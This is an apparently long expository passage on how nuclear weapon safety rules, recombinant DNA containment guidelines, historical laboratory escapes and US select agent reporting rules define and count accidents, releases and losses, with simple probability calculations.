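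Unlike reliability, which is about what must work, safety in this sense is about how the weapon fails. The weapon has to meet the safety requirements in an accident "with or without human intervention". If a fire melts a bomb's weak link, the bomb becomes a dud without anyone having to notice the fire or make a decision. The design has succeeded, even though a dud falls short on the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

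Old weapons stayed in service after new designs arrived. In 1974, a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or refitted. William Stevens, a former Sandia official, described the response as "mostly delaying actions" in a history that the National Security Archive obtained. Sandia staff then toured with a display board of weapon parts that they had burned and crushed, which infuriated some defence officials. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney did not permanently ban the peacetime loading of one suspect missile, the SRAM, on alert bombers until 1990.

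### What one in a million means

If each of $n$ weapons or accidents carries an independent chance $p$ of a detonation, the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n \approx np \quad \text{when } np \text{ is small.}$$

The US stockpile peaked in the 1960s at roughly 30,000 weapons. If every weapon had met the limit of one in a billion, the chance of at least one accidental detonation in normal conditions over their lifetimes would have been about one in 33,000.

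For abnormal conditions, we need a count of accidents. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describe 32. At one in a million each, the total chance is about one in 31,000. But the limit applies to each weapon exposed, and Palomares and Thule exposed four each. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study which found that at least 1,200 US weapons had been involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968. If all of those weapons had been fully exposed to abnormal conditions, which is surely too pessimistic, the total would be about one in 830.

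Nearly all of the 32 accidents happened before these limits existed, so the figures do not describe the weapons involved. One in a million is a requirement for later designs, and nobody had measured a risk that low in the bombs that fell on Goldsboro.

The historical record can tell us something about the older weapons, though not much. The official summaries say that there has never been even a partial accidental nuclear detonation. Treating the 32 accidents as equal and independent trials, the largest value of $p$ that would still give a clean record 5% of the time solves

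$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx 0.089.$$

A record of 32 accidents without a detonation is compatible with a risk of almost 9% per accident, about 90,000 times the modern limit of one in a million. To show from experience alone, with the same confidence, that the risk is below that limit, the Air Force would need about three million accidents without a detonation.

Engineers therefore have to estimate the figure from tests and arguments about how parts fail. Suppose each of two strong links has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing dangerously in a crash. If the failures are independent, both links will fail in one crash in a million. If a further one crash in 100,000 makes both fail together, the true risk is about eleven times the limit. According to the same history by Stevens, a senior safety official at a US weapons laboratory wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and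 cannot ever be really known".

Even the number 32 is uncertain. The official list had only 17 accidents in 1968, according to Maggelet and Oskins's *How Many Broken Arrows?* (2014), and the 1980 version omits four accidents involving Thor missile launches at Johnston Island in 1962. During the 1960s, the military circulated a much broader compilation to its commanders, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2023), which has since been declassified. It included incidents as well as accidents, so the total depends partly on where officials draw the line between them.

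### Five code words

The line matters because it decides who gets a telephone call. US forces report trouble with nuclear weapons under code words, whose definitions appear in a table by Kristensen, in *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear*:

| Code word | Event |
|---|---|
| Nucflash | An accidental or unauthorized launch that could create a risk of war |
| Broken Arrow | A nuclear weapon accident that creates no risk of nuclear war |
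| Empty Quiver | The seizure, theft or loss of a nuclear weapon |
| Bent Spear | A significant incident that falls short of an accident |
| Dull Sword | Any lesser event or deficiency |

The code words grade events by type and by the risk of war, not by the number of people hurt. Broken Arrow covers both the loss of a bomb off Tybee Island, which did no harm, and the contamination at Palomares. Nucflash ranks above every other report in this system, even if nobody is injured. The Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026) gives it that rank and defines it more broadly, as any event, accident or incident that could create a risk of nuclear war.

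The circumstances of an accident can therefore change its category. *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, a copy of text from a reporting manual, contains a sample Nucflash message in which a fighter with a nuclear warhead crashes near a Russian battle group. The same crash in Nebraska would be a Broken Arrow, because Russia would have no reason to wonder whether it was an attack. Such reports also help the United States to fulfil a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon Incidents* (2010).

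Bent Spear and Dull Sword are the terms for less serious events. One Bent Spear happened on 19 January 1966, two days after Palomares, when sailors on the destroyer USS *Luce* dropped a nuclear-armed missile and dented its warhead. Kristensen obtained an Air Force list with 237 Dull Swords since 2001 and no Bent Spears, not even the 2007 Minot flight, which the press had widely called one. Until 2005, the Air Force deleted its Dull Sword records once it had fixed the problem, or after two years, even though these events were the most likely to give early warning.

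The code word Empty Quiver covers both loss and theft. This makes sense for whoever raises the alarm, since a missing weapon looks the same at first whether it was stolen or misplaced. The rules go further and treat every nuclear weapon incident as hostile until an investigation proves otherwise. But the code word does not record whether the guards or the paperwork failed. Loss is also part of the official definition of an accident, so a jettisoned bomb that nobody can find seems to fit both Broken Arrow and Empty Quiver.

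The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Accident Response Procedures (NARP)* (2013) defines the "weapon recovery" phase of the response as assessing, stabilizing and packing up a damaged weapon at the accident site. This phase does not include searching for a lost or stolen weapon.

The same manual requires the lowest level of command that knows of an accident to report it by voice within 15 minutes and in writing within an hour. Both deadlines run from when the accident occurs, so if nobody notices it for a day, both will have passed before anyone can report it.

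### When a safeguard causes the accident

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the locks, guards and sensors people naturally add after an accident can themselves cause accidents. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow thought that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that combine *interactive complexity*, where parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, with *tight coupling*, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

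Sagan's best example is the B-52 that caught fire over Greenland while serving as a safeguard for the base at Thule. The base had a radar to warn of Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with the base, the bomber's crew could look down and report whether somebody had attacked it or its communications had merely failed. Had the bomber crashed into the radar station, headquarters would have lost the radar and the bomber at the same moment, much as it would have in a real attack. The bomber was flying there only because of this extra check.

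According to Reese, crews on early bombers took the safety pins out of the bomb racks for takeoff and landing so that they could jettison the weapon in an emergency. With the pins out, a single fault in the rack could drop the bomb, as happened at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico and at Florence, South Carolina. Later racks have a lock that the crew can operate from the cockpit and that stays locked if it fails.

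A toy model shows when another safeguard stops being worth it. Suppose that each of $n$ safeguards has a chance $p$ of failing to stop an accident and a chance $h$ of starting one. If these chances are small and independent, the overall risk is roughly

$$R(n) = p^n + nh.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $h$ at 0.05%, the risk is 1.05% with one safeguard and 0.11% with two. A third raises it to 0.15%, because there is almost nothing left for it to prevent and it adds hazards of its own.

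Redundancy can work even less well when people rely on it. In a later article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan points out that a guard who knows others are watching may watch less carefully. If one guard alone misses 10% of intruders, two equally careful guards will both miss only 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 40%, they will both miss 16%, more than one careful guard would miss alone. A similar effect may help explain why four groups in turn neglected their checks at Minot. Sagan adds that extra protection can encourage managers to take bigger risks.

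The opposing school is *high reliability theory*. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few disasters, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly, checks overlapped, and junior staff had the authority to stop an operation. On this view, redundancy works when the organization around it is good. La Porte objected that Sagan had made the theory sound too optimistic. He said the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organizations can rule out accidents.

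Both sides can cite Goldsboro as evidence. A high reliability theorist can correctly say that the last safeguard held, and that engineers studied the accident and designed better bombs. But the bomb's four mechanisms gave much less protection than four independent ones would have. If each had a separate 1% chance of failing, a crash would leave exactly one working about four times in a million. This happened at Goldsboro, one of 32 listed US accidents, because one mechanism gave no protection in the air and a single event disabled two others.

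Learning was also slow and met resistance. The bombers kept flying for seven years, and defence officials were still putting off Sandia's engineers in the 1970s. When Sandia's managers offered the Air Force "goofproofers", devices to guard against handling errors, officers replied that the Air Force had no goof-offs, according to the National Security Archive.

On the whole, Sagan's side of the argument is stronger for people and procedures, but the bomb designers found a partial answer for hardware. They can give two strong links different patterns and choose a weak link that will melt first. It is much harder to make two crews independent when they have the same training and are reading the same wrong document.

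## From 1974: laboratory containment and the first rules on escape

Like the bomb designers with their paired switches, biologists who had begun moving genes between species in the 1970s looked for safeguards that would not fail together. Their rules required the altered organisms to be kept inside the laboratory. For riskier experiments, the rules also required organisms so weak that they were expected to die if they escaped.

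In the new technique, *recombinant DNA*, researchers cut DNA from two sources, join the pieces and put them into a host cell, which copies the foreign genes each time it divides. By 1976 they had put genes from toads and fruit flies into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). Nobody could rule out that this might produce something dangerous, although there were no known cases.

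### The moratorium and Asilomar

Scientists in the field were the first to ask for a pause. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One was giving bacteria a drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria.

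The letter also called for an international meeting, which was held at the Asilomar Conference Center in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). About 150 people came, including 16 from the press and four lawyers. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead behind suitable barriers and that a few experiments should be postponed. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

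Barriers are hard to match to risks that nobody has measured. The committee that turned these principles into rules for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) admitted that, until there were data, the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". Its members split eight to four in a vote on how to contain DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates. Most critics who wrote in about an early draft of the rules thought it too lax, while others thought it too strict.

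The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1976) released the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and said they were stricter than Asilomar's. The Asilomar recommendations, for instance, let researchers put a harmless segment of the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli* with minimal containment, while the NIH required one of its two highest grades of laboratory for the same work. The guidelines were not law, and at first they bound only research that the NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the work they funded. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grant.

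### Four grades of laboratory

*Physical containment* means the working practices, equipment and buildings that keep an organism in. The guidelines set four levels, P1 to P4, modelled roughly on an existing scheme for known infectious agents. These levels were the forerunners of today's biosafety levels 1 to 4. The AI company Anthropic later named its "AI safety levels" after the biosafety levels.

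| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| P1 (minimal) | Standard laboratory practice on open benches, with no special equipment and no barrier to visitors |
| P2 (low) | A steam sterilizer in the building, safety cabinets for work that throws up a lot of fine droplets, and limited access during experiments |
| P3 (moderate) | Separation from public areas by air locks or double doors, air that flows inward, and cabinets for all work with open vessels |
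| P4 (high) | A separate building or sealed interior area, showers and a change of clothes, and treatment of all liquid waste and exhaust air |

At P3, the air pressure in the laboratory is lower than in the corridor, so air flows in when somebody opens a door. At P4, builders also seal the gaps where pipes and cables pass through the walls.

The NIH thought bacteria were most likely to escape the laboratory through its workers. A shower can wash bacteria off the skin, but an infected worker still carries them out through the air locks. The guidelines therefore describe containment equipment as an aid to good technique that cannot replace it.

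### Organisms that should die outside

*Biological containment* means using hosts that can hardly survive outside special laboratory conditions. The plasmids or viruses that carry genes into the hosts are chosen by the same standard. The usual host was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. Some critics wanted the NIH to ban it because other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. The NIH replied that K-12 does not usually settle there, even in large doses, and that scientists knew more about it than about any alternative.

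*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains the three levels. EK1 is ordinary K-12 with plasmids or viruses that are unlikely to spread. At EK2, scientists weaken the bacterium, the plasmid or virus, or both. They might make the bacterium dependent on an unusual nutrient or sensitive to bile salts, or use a plasmid that stops working at body temperature. EK3 is an EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977, the NIH had certified a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

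The guidelines gave EK2 a number. The chance that a cloned piece of DNA survives in a natural environment must be no greater than $10^{-8}$, or one in 100 million. If $N$ cells get out and each has a chance $s$ of surviving, the expected number of survivors is $Ns$. Singer writes of laboratory accidents that might involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. For 1,000 cells at the EK2 limit,

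$$Ns = 1{,}000 \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-5},$$

so about one such accident in 100,000 would leave a survivor. But a dense culture can hold around a billion cells per millilitre. At the same limit, a spilled millilitre would leave about ten survivors, and ten litres would leave about 100,000. The guidelines capped experiments that make a known harmful product at ten litres, unless the committee allowed more.

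A survivor might also multiply. The NIH expected most altered bacteria to lose out to natural ones, because an unneeded foreign gene is a burden. Suppose the altered strain starts as 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its rival. After $t$ generations of the rival, the ratio of altered to natural cells is

$$r(t) = 9 \times 2^{-0.1t},$$

which falls to one in a million after about 231 generations, or just under ten days if the rival divides every hour. (The NIH's own figures are 207 generations and about eight days. It seems to have counted the slower strain's generations and then treated them as an hour long.)

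The calculation fails if the new gene is useful to the bacterium. A drug-resistance gene can help it wherever people take the drug, and a gene for digesting a new nutrient can help wherever that nutrient is plentiful. The guidelines banned giving microbes drug resistance they do not acquire naturally if this could make a drug used in medicine or farming less effective.

DNA can also escape when its host dies, because bacteria pass genes to one another. *Appendix I* of a later edition of the guidelines counts DNA as having escaped whether it gets out in a surviving organism or is transferred to another one. If a K-12 cell in somebody's gut passes its plasmid to another bacterium and then dies, the DNA has still escaped.

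### Expecting the barriers to fail

The NIH gave two reasons for its confidence in the guidelines. It believed that the barriers made an escape highly improbable. It also believed that an organism that did escape would do no serious harm. It needed the second argument because it conceded "some statistical probability" that altered organisms would get out. We can separate the two parts:

$$P(\text{lasting escape}) = P(\text{gets out}) \times P(\text{survives} \mid \text{gets out}).$$

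Better buildings reduce the first factor, and weaker organisms reduce the second. The guidelines let researchers trade one safeguard for the other, within limits. For example, a researcher inserting random fragments of DNA from adult primates into *E. coli* could use a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host. The first option was on hold because there was no EK3 host.

Singer says that physical and biological containment each guard against failures in the other. A hole in a filter, for example, does not change a bacterium's need for nutrients. But both can fail at once in a worker's gut. K-12 survives passage through the gut, and antibiotics or certain digestive conditions may help it settle there. The guidelines recommended that people taking antibiotics or with one of these conditions stay away from the work until the treatment or condition had ended.

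The NIH banned some experiments even behind the strongest combination of barriers, because the damage could be too great if containment failed. Researchers could not clone the genes for botulinum toxin or use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens. The NIH also banned every deliberate release of an altered organism into the environment.

Earlier containment rules had concentrated on keeping a microbe in. These rules also limited what it could do if it got out, so an escape was no longer necessarily a disaster. The scientist in charge still had to report to the NIH in writing any accident in which a worker swallowed recombinant material, got it through the skin, or probably inhaled it after a heavy release of droplets. The scientist also had to report any incident that seriously exposed staff or threatened to contaminate the environment.

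These are breach triggers, since they apply whether or not anyone falls ill. But the scientist also had to report a worker's serious or prolonged illness, even if nobody could recall an accident. An unexplained illness may be the first sign that a barrier has failed. The clause sets no deadline or recovery condition.

These rules applied only to recombinant DNA. The best-known escapes of the following years involved older pathogens that were dangerous without genetic engineering.

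### The return of H1N1 influenza, 1977

In May 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northeastern China, reached the Soviet Union soon afterwards and then spread around the world. Human H1N1 had died out in 1957, when another type replaced it. People born since then had no immunity, so the virus mostly infected the young.

The strongest evidence about the 1977 virus's origin is genetic. Influenza viruses pick up mutations at a fairly steady rate as they spread, so a strain that had circulated undetected since 1950 should have shown about 27 years of change. The 1977 virus was nearly identical to samples from around 1950. *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977* reports that some scientists first suggested the virus had lain dormant or evolved slowly in animals, but that most now assume a still-unidentified laboratory had kept it frozen.

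Storage in a freezer explains where the virus had been, but not how it got out. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives two likely answers: a laboratory accident, or an escape from a trial of a live vaccine, which contains a weakened virus that can still multiply. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, many but not all samples from the outbreak grew poorly at higher temperatures, which is typical of strains for live vaccines.

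There is also some circumstantial evidence. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from a new H1N1 strain, after reports that several researchers outside Western Europe planned to develop them. That strain differed from the one that returned a year later, so the warning shows interest in H1N1 vaccines but does not connect any trial with the outbreak.

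*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental release as established, whereas *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* considers the theories of escape unconfirmed. The case that the virus had been frozen is strong, but the evidence does not settle whether it spread from an accident or a trial. The difference matters for any definition of escape, because in an accident the virus gets past a barrier unintentionally, while in a trial researchers deliberately give it to volunteers and lose control when it spreads to other people. If the trial theory is right, the virus spread around the world even though it had been weakened.

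The few mutations it had gained suggest that it left storage about a year before anyone detected it, and whoever released it may never have known they had done so.

### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. On 11 August 1978, Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill. Doctors recognized the disease as smallpox only on 24 August, and she died on 11 September. Her mother caught it from her and recovered.

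Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox. No natural cases remained anywhere, so a laboratory was the likely source, and her virus matched a strain that researchers downstairs had been handling in late July. A government inquiry led by the bacteriologist R. A. Shooter concluded that she had caught it from there, probably through an air duct. The authorities prosecuted the university under workplace safety law, but other experts disputed the duct theory and the magistrates acquitted the university. The virus almost certainly came from the laboratory, but how it reached her is still unknown.

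WHO inspectors had already found the laboratory's facilities below standard, and the university planned to close it at the end of the year. The first sign that the virus had escaped was the illness of a woman who did not work with smallpox, and her doctors took almost two weeks to identify what she had.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

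The most persuasive evidence is the location of the cases. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues, who investigated in the early 1990s, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military microbiology facility. Livestock had died further along the same line. Bad meat would not explain why the cases lined up with the wind. Local pathologists had also kept tissue from the victims, which showed that they had inhaled the spores.

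*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes an accidental plume of spores from a production plant. An earlier genetic study, *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, found the strain consistent with claims that it was Anthrax 836, a Soviet weapon strain from a rodent in the 1950s. This genetic evidence is weaker than the map, because related strains occur across Europe and Asia.

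According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note, but nobody recorded the removal in the official log, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. If he is right, the plant discovered the breach within hours, and the long delay was in admitting it. The state had a strong reason to keep quiet, because it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, and an honest report would have exposed a banned programme.

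### What European and international law calls an escape

European and international law later defined several kinds of escape and release for altered organisms. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), which replaced a law of 1990, covers genetically modified micro-organisms. It defines *contained use* as work with them under specific measures "to limit their contact with" people and the environment. Because the measures need only "limit" contact, contained use does not mean that nothing will get out. Like the NIH guidelines, the directive has four levels of containment, and it generally requires the stricter measures where there is doubt.

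The same directive defines an *accident* as an incident involving "a significant and unintended release" during contained use that could present an immediate or delayed hazard. The person or organization responsible for the work must tell the national authority immediately. The authority must then alert any other member state that might be affected, and the European Commission keeps a register of accidents.

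A separate law, Directive 2001/18/EC, defines *deliberate release* as intentionally introducing a modified organism into the environment without specific containment measures, as in a field trial of a crop.

Article 17 of *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, requires a state to notify its neighbours when it knows of a release that leads, or may lead, to the *unintentional transboundary movement* of a living modified organism. The duty applies only if the movement is likely to have significant adverse effects on biological diversity, with risks to human health also taken into account.

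| Term | Breach | Risk or harm | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained use | None needed; it describes the normal work | None needed | Not part of the test |
| Accident | A significant release | A possible hazard is enough | The release must be unintended |
| Deliberate release | None needed; there are no specific containment measures | None needed | The introduction must be intentional |
| Unintentional transboundary movement (duty to notify) | A release that crosses a border or may do so | Significant adverse effects must be likely | The movement must be unintentional |

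None of the four requires actual harm or has a recovery condition. The directive covers a hazard that "could" arise, but the Protocol requires harm to be likely, which gives a government that would rather not report more discretion. The word "significant" is open to interpretation in both, and the directive's list of definitions does not explain it. A small spill that its owner considers insignificant would not count as an accident.

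The directive also does not specify whose intention counts. If a disgruntled technician carries a modified virus out of the building, the technician intends the release but the laboratory does not. The sensible reading is that the intention of the user, here the laboratory, counts, because the user has the duty to report and counting the technician's intention would exempt sabotage from reporting. In the Protocol, "unintentional" describes the movement across the border, so a country that approved a field trial could have to give notice if the plants spread into a neighbouring state, even though the original release was deliberate.

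The 1977 influenza shows why this distinction is useful. If the virus had been a modified organism and had come from a vaccine trial, the researchers could have argued that they gave it to volunteers deliberately, but not that they meant it to cross borders. The Protocol would still have required nothing until the government knew of the release, and the government may never have known.

By contrast, if the anthrax strain released at Sverdlovsk had been modified, the release would have immediately met the directive's test for an accident. The Protocol would probably not have applied, though, because the plume came down deep inside Soviet territory.

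Neither the EU directives nor the Protocol would have covered the Birmingham smallpox, because nobody had genetically modified it. The US select agent rules, which date from 1996, instead apply to a list of dangerous organisms and toxins.

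## From 1996: theft, loss and release as reporting duties

Unlike the rules on altered organisms, which addressed what researchers might create, the US select agent rules came from worry about who could get hold of existing pathogens and toxins.

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes to researchers. He gave false credentials. The supplier sent the vials and grew suspicious only when he called to ask why they were taking so long. No law stopped a private citizen from owning plague bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

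Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Laboratories then had to register before they shipped or received a listed agent. A laboratory that already had anthrax and kept it on site did not have to register.

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. There was no national register of laboratories that held the strain, so the FBI had to work out which ones did. It eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who looked after a flask of the spores. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came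 from. If the FBI was right, a register would have helped it draw up a list of suspects but would not have stopped Ivins, who was an authorized holder.

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended registration to anyone who possesses or uses a listed agent. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported that the first rules under the act would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had only 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people approved to handle the agents, all of whom had passed an FBI records check. The act also requires an annual count of thefts, losses and releases for Congress, according to the program's *Report to Congress* (2021).

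### What a laboratory must report

The reporting duty is in section 73.19 of *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers three events:

| Event | Meaning | Whom the laboratory must notify |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Somebody takes the agent without authorization | The programme and law enforcement |
| Loss | The laboratory cannot account for the agent | The programme and law enforcement |
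| Release | The agent exposes a worker or gets outside the primary barriers | The programme |

For each of them, the laboratory must telephone, fax or email one of the programme's two agencies "immediately" upon discovery, either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). For a theft or loss, the laboratory must name the agent, the room it went missing from and the police forces notified, and estimate how much is missing and when it disappeared. For a release, it must report how many people may have been exposed, what the hazards are and what staff have done about them. A full written report, on APHIS/CDC Form 3, is due within seven calendar days.

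A laboratory must report a theft or loss even if it has recovered the material or identified whoever was responsible. Without this clause, a manager who noticed vials missing from a rack could spend a week searching the freezers before deciding whether there was anything to report. Releases have no such clause and need none, because cleaning up a spill does not undo the release.

The section has no minimum amount for living agents, but most of the rules don't apply to a researcher who holds no more than 1,000 milligrams of ricin or one milligram of botulinum toxin. Presumably toxins are treated differently because, unlike plague bacteria, they can't reproduce.

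### A needle stick and a leaking centrifuge

The Federal Select Agent Program teaches these rules at its workshops through invented incidents. In one from its 2018 training, a researcher about to infect a ferret with a dangerous bird flu virus accidentally pricks themselves with the needle. The wound bleeds, a colleague gives first aid, and the health staff watch for a fever. The laboratory must report the incident whether or not a fever develops.

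In another example, a safety cup fails in a centrifuge inside a safety cabinet, and a sample of plague bacteria leaks out. The bacteria are still behind the primary barrier, the cabinet, so the laboratory does not have to report the leak.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3 Incident Notification and Reporting* (2020) also describes a technician who scratches a gloved hand while bagging empty mouse cages. Colleagues had worked with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long feverish illness, in the same laboratory a week earlier. A doctor prescribes antibiotics. The incident is not reportable either, because staff had disinfected the cages and no select agent was in the room.

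Whether an event is reportable depends on where the agent went, or may have gone, in relation to its barriers. An injury, a course of antibiotics or a frightening mess is not enough, and a breach must be reported even if everyone stays healthy. This is a fairly pure breach trigger. A needle stick inside a safety cabinet counts because the worker's hands are on the same side of the glass as the agent, and the only barrier left is the skin. Harm is considered later in the form, where the laboratory rates the severity of the incident. Symptoms in a worker, or an agent that has got out of the laboratory, put the incident in the highest class.

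One of the 2018 cases applies the principle broadly. A laboratory tries to kill the agent in some samples so that colleagues can study them in a room with weaker containment. A researcher there notices an unusual label and finds that the agent is still alive. Nobody has opened a tube, so nobody has been exposed, but the samples have sat unsecured for three days. The programme counts this as reportable because the samples were outside the registered space. The barrier here is the boundary of the room on the registration form, which the agent crossed inside closed tubes.

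The regulations do not define "theft", "loss" or "release"; the meanings in the table come from the programme's guidance. In January 2024, the CDC proposed adding definitions in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). Its definition of "release" would cover any breach of protective equipment in the presence of an agent, and any failure of containment equipment that probably let an agent out. This might reverse the answer on the centrifuge, because the safety cup is containment equipment and its failure let the sample out, though only into the machine. That December, the CDC issued a final rule under the same title that changed the list of agents and left the other proposals for later. The regulations in force in August 2026 still had none of these definitions.

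### When the clock starts

The time from an event to the report of it has two parts:

$$t_{\text{report}} - t_{\text{event}} = \underbrace{(t_{\text{discovery}} - t_{\text{event}})}_{\text{detection delay}} + \underbrace{(t_{\text{report}} - t_{\text{discovery}})}_{\text{reporting delay}}$$

"Immediately upon discovery" limits only the reporting delay.

In a good example from the 2020 training, a patient comes back from Southeast Asia and goes to a hospital. The doctors suspect something dangerous but do not tell the hospital's laboratory, where staff make smears of the sample at an open bench. Their identification machine matches it to a fairly harmless bacterium. A technician doubts the result, repeats the tests inside a safety cabinet and sends the sample to the state laboratory. That laboratory identifies *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, which causes melioidosis, an often fatal disease.

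All the work on the open bench now counts as a release. The hospital has to report it, although it isn't registered and nobody there knew they were handling a select agent. On the form, the date of the incident is 13 June, the day of the earliest exposure, and the date of notification is 22 June. The nine-day gap isn't necessarily a violation, because the hospital had nothing to report until somebody identified the organism.

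For a loss, the programme asks for the date when the laboratory first found that it could not account for the agent, so on paper the incident seems to begin on the day it was discovered. The laboratory has to estimate separately how long the agent had been missing. The written report is due within seven days of the first notification, so a laboratory that telephones late also gets a later deadline for its form.

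A laboratory can therefore comply with section 73.19 while rarely checking its freezers. Counting the deadline from the event itself would not solve this, because a laboratory can't report something it doesn't know about. A duty to check would help. The best example in the regulations is the rule on shipments. If a shipment has not arrived within 48 hours of its expected delivery, the recipient must notify the programme immediately, even if nobody suspects a theft.

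Inventories serve some of the same purpose for freezers. A laboratory must record each agent in long-term storage, where it is, who took it out and who put it back. The record includes the current amount of a toxin in milligrams, but for a living agent it gives the quantity acquired, in units such as vials or tubes. The inventory would therefore still balance if somebody stole a living agent by taking a drop from a vial to grow elsewhere and putting the vial back.

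### 273 releases and no thefts

In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. Nobody fell ill from any of the releases.

One laboratory found its missing material after the FBI had heard about the loss. The other eight losses were record-keeping issues and "not the actual loss of material", according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Often somebody had used up or destroyed the agent without updating the inventory. These still met the programme's definition of loss, which depends on whether the laboratory can account for the agent.

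Releases are far more common, and a growing share of the reports come from laboratories exempt from registration, such as hospital laboratories that find an agent in a patient's sample.

| Reports | Registered laboratories | Unregistered laboratories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases, 2015–2017 | 327 | 339 | 666 |
| Releases and losses, 2017–2019 | 296 | 383 | 679 |
| Releases, 2024 | 83 | 190 | 273 |

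Unregistered laboratories sent in about half of the release reports in 2015–2017 and 70% of those in 2024. Their incidents also involve more people. In 2024, they arranged health checks or treatment for 876 people, between four and five for each report, while registered laboratories did so for 69 people, or about two for each release that exposed anyone. Registered laboratories know what they are handling, whereas hospital laboratories tend to find out after several people have worked on the sample. The most common causes of releases at registered laboratories in 2015–2017 were spills (25%) and failures of protective equipment (20%).

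Laboratories do report incidents that hurt nobody. They have reported hundreds, including 42 in 2024 that carried little or no risk of exposure. A rule that required reports only after someone was harmed would have produced none of these reports.

They do not show how many releases there were. If $N$ is the true number, $d$ the share that somebody notices and $r$ the share of those that the laboratory reports, the number of reports is

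$$R = N \times d \times r.$$

If laboratories notice half of their releases and report 80% of those, 273 reports mean there were about 680 releases. If they notice one in ten and report them all, there were 2,730. A fall in $R$ is just as hard to interpret. Registered laboratories reported about 109 releases a year in 2015–2017 and 83 in 2024. They may have become more careful or less observant, and there are also fewer of them than in 2015.

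Officials have a partial check on the hospitals. A laboratory that identifies a select agent must report this separately, whether or not there was a release. Based on the programme's percentages, unregistered laboratories sent roughly 360 such reports in 2024. In many of the cases without a release report, staff may have kept the sample in a biosafety cabinet throughout. But officials can at least ask about these cases, which they cannot do for a torn glove that nobody noticed.

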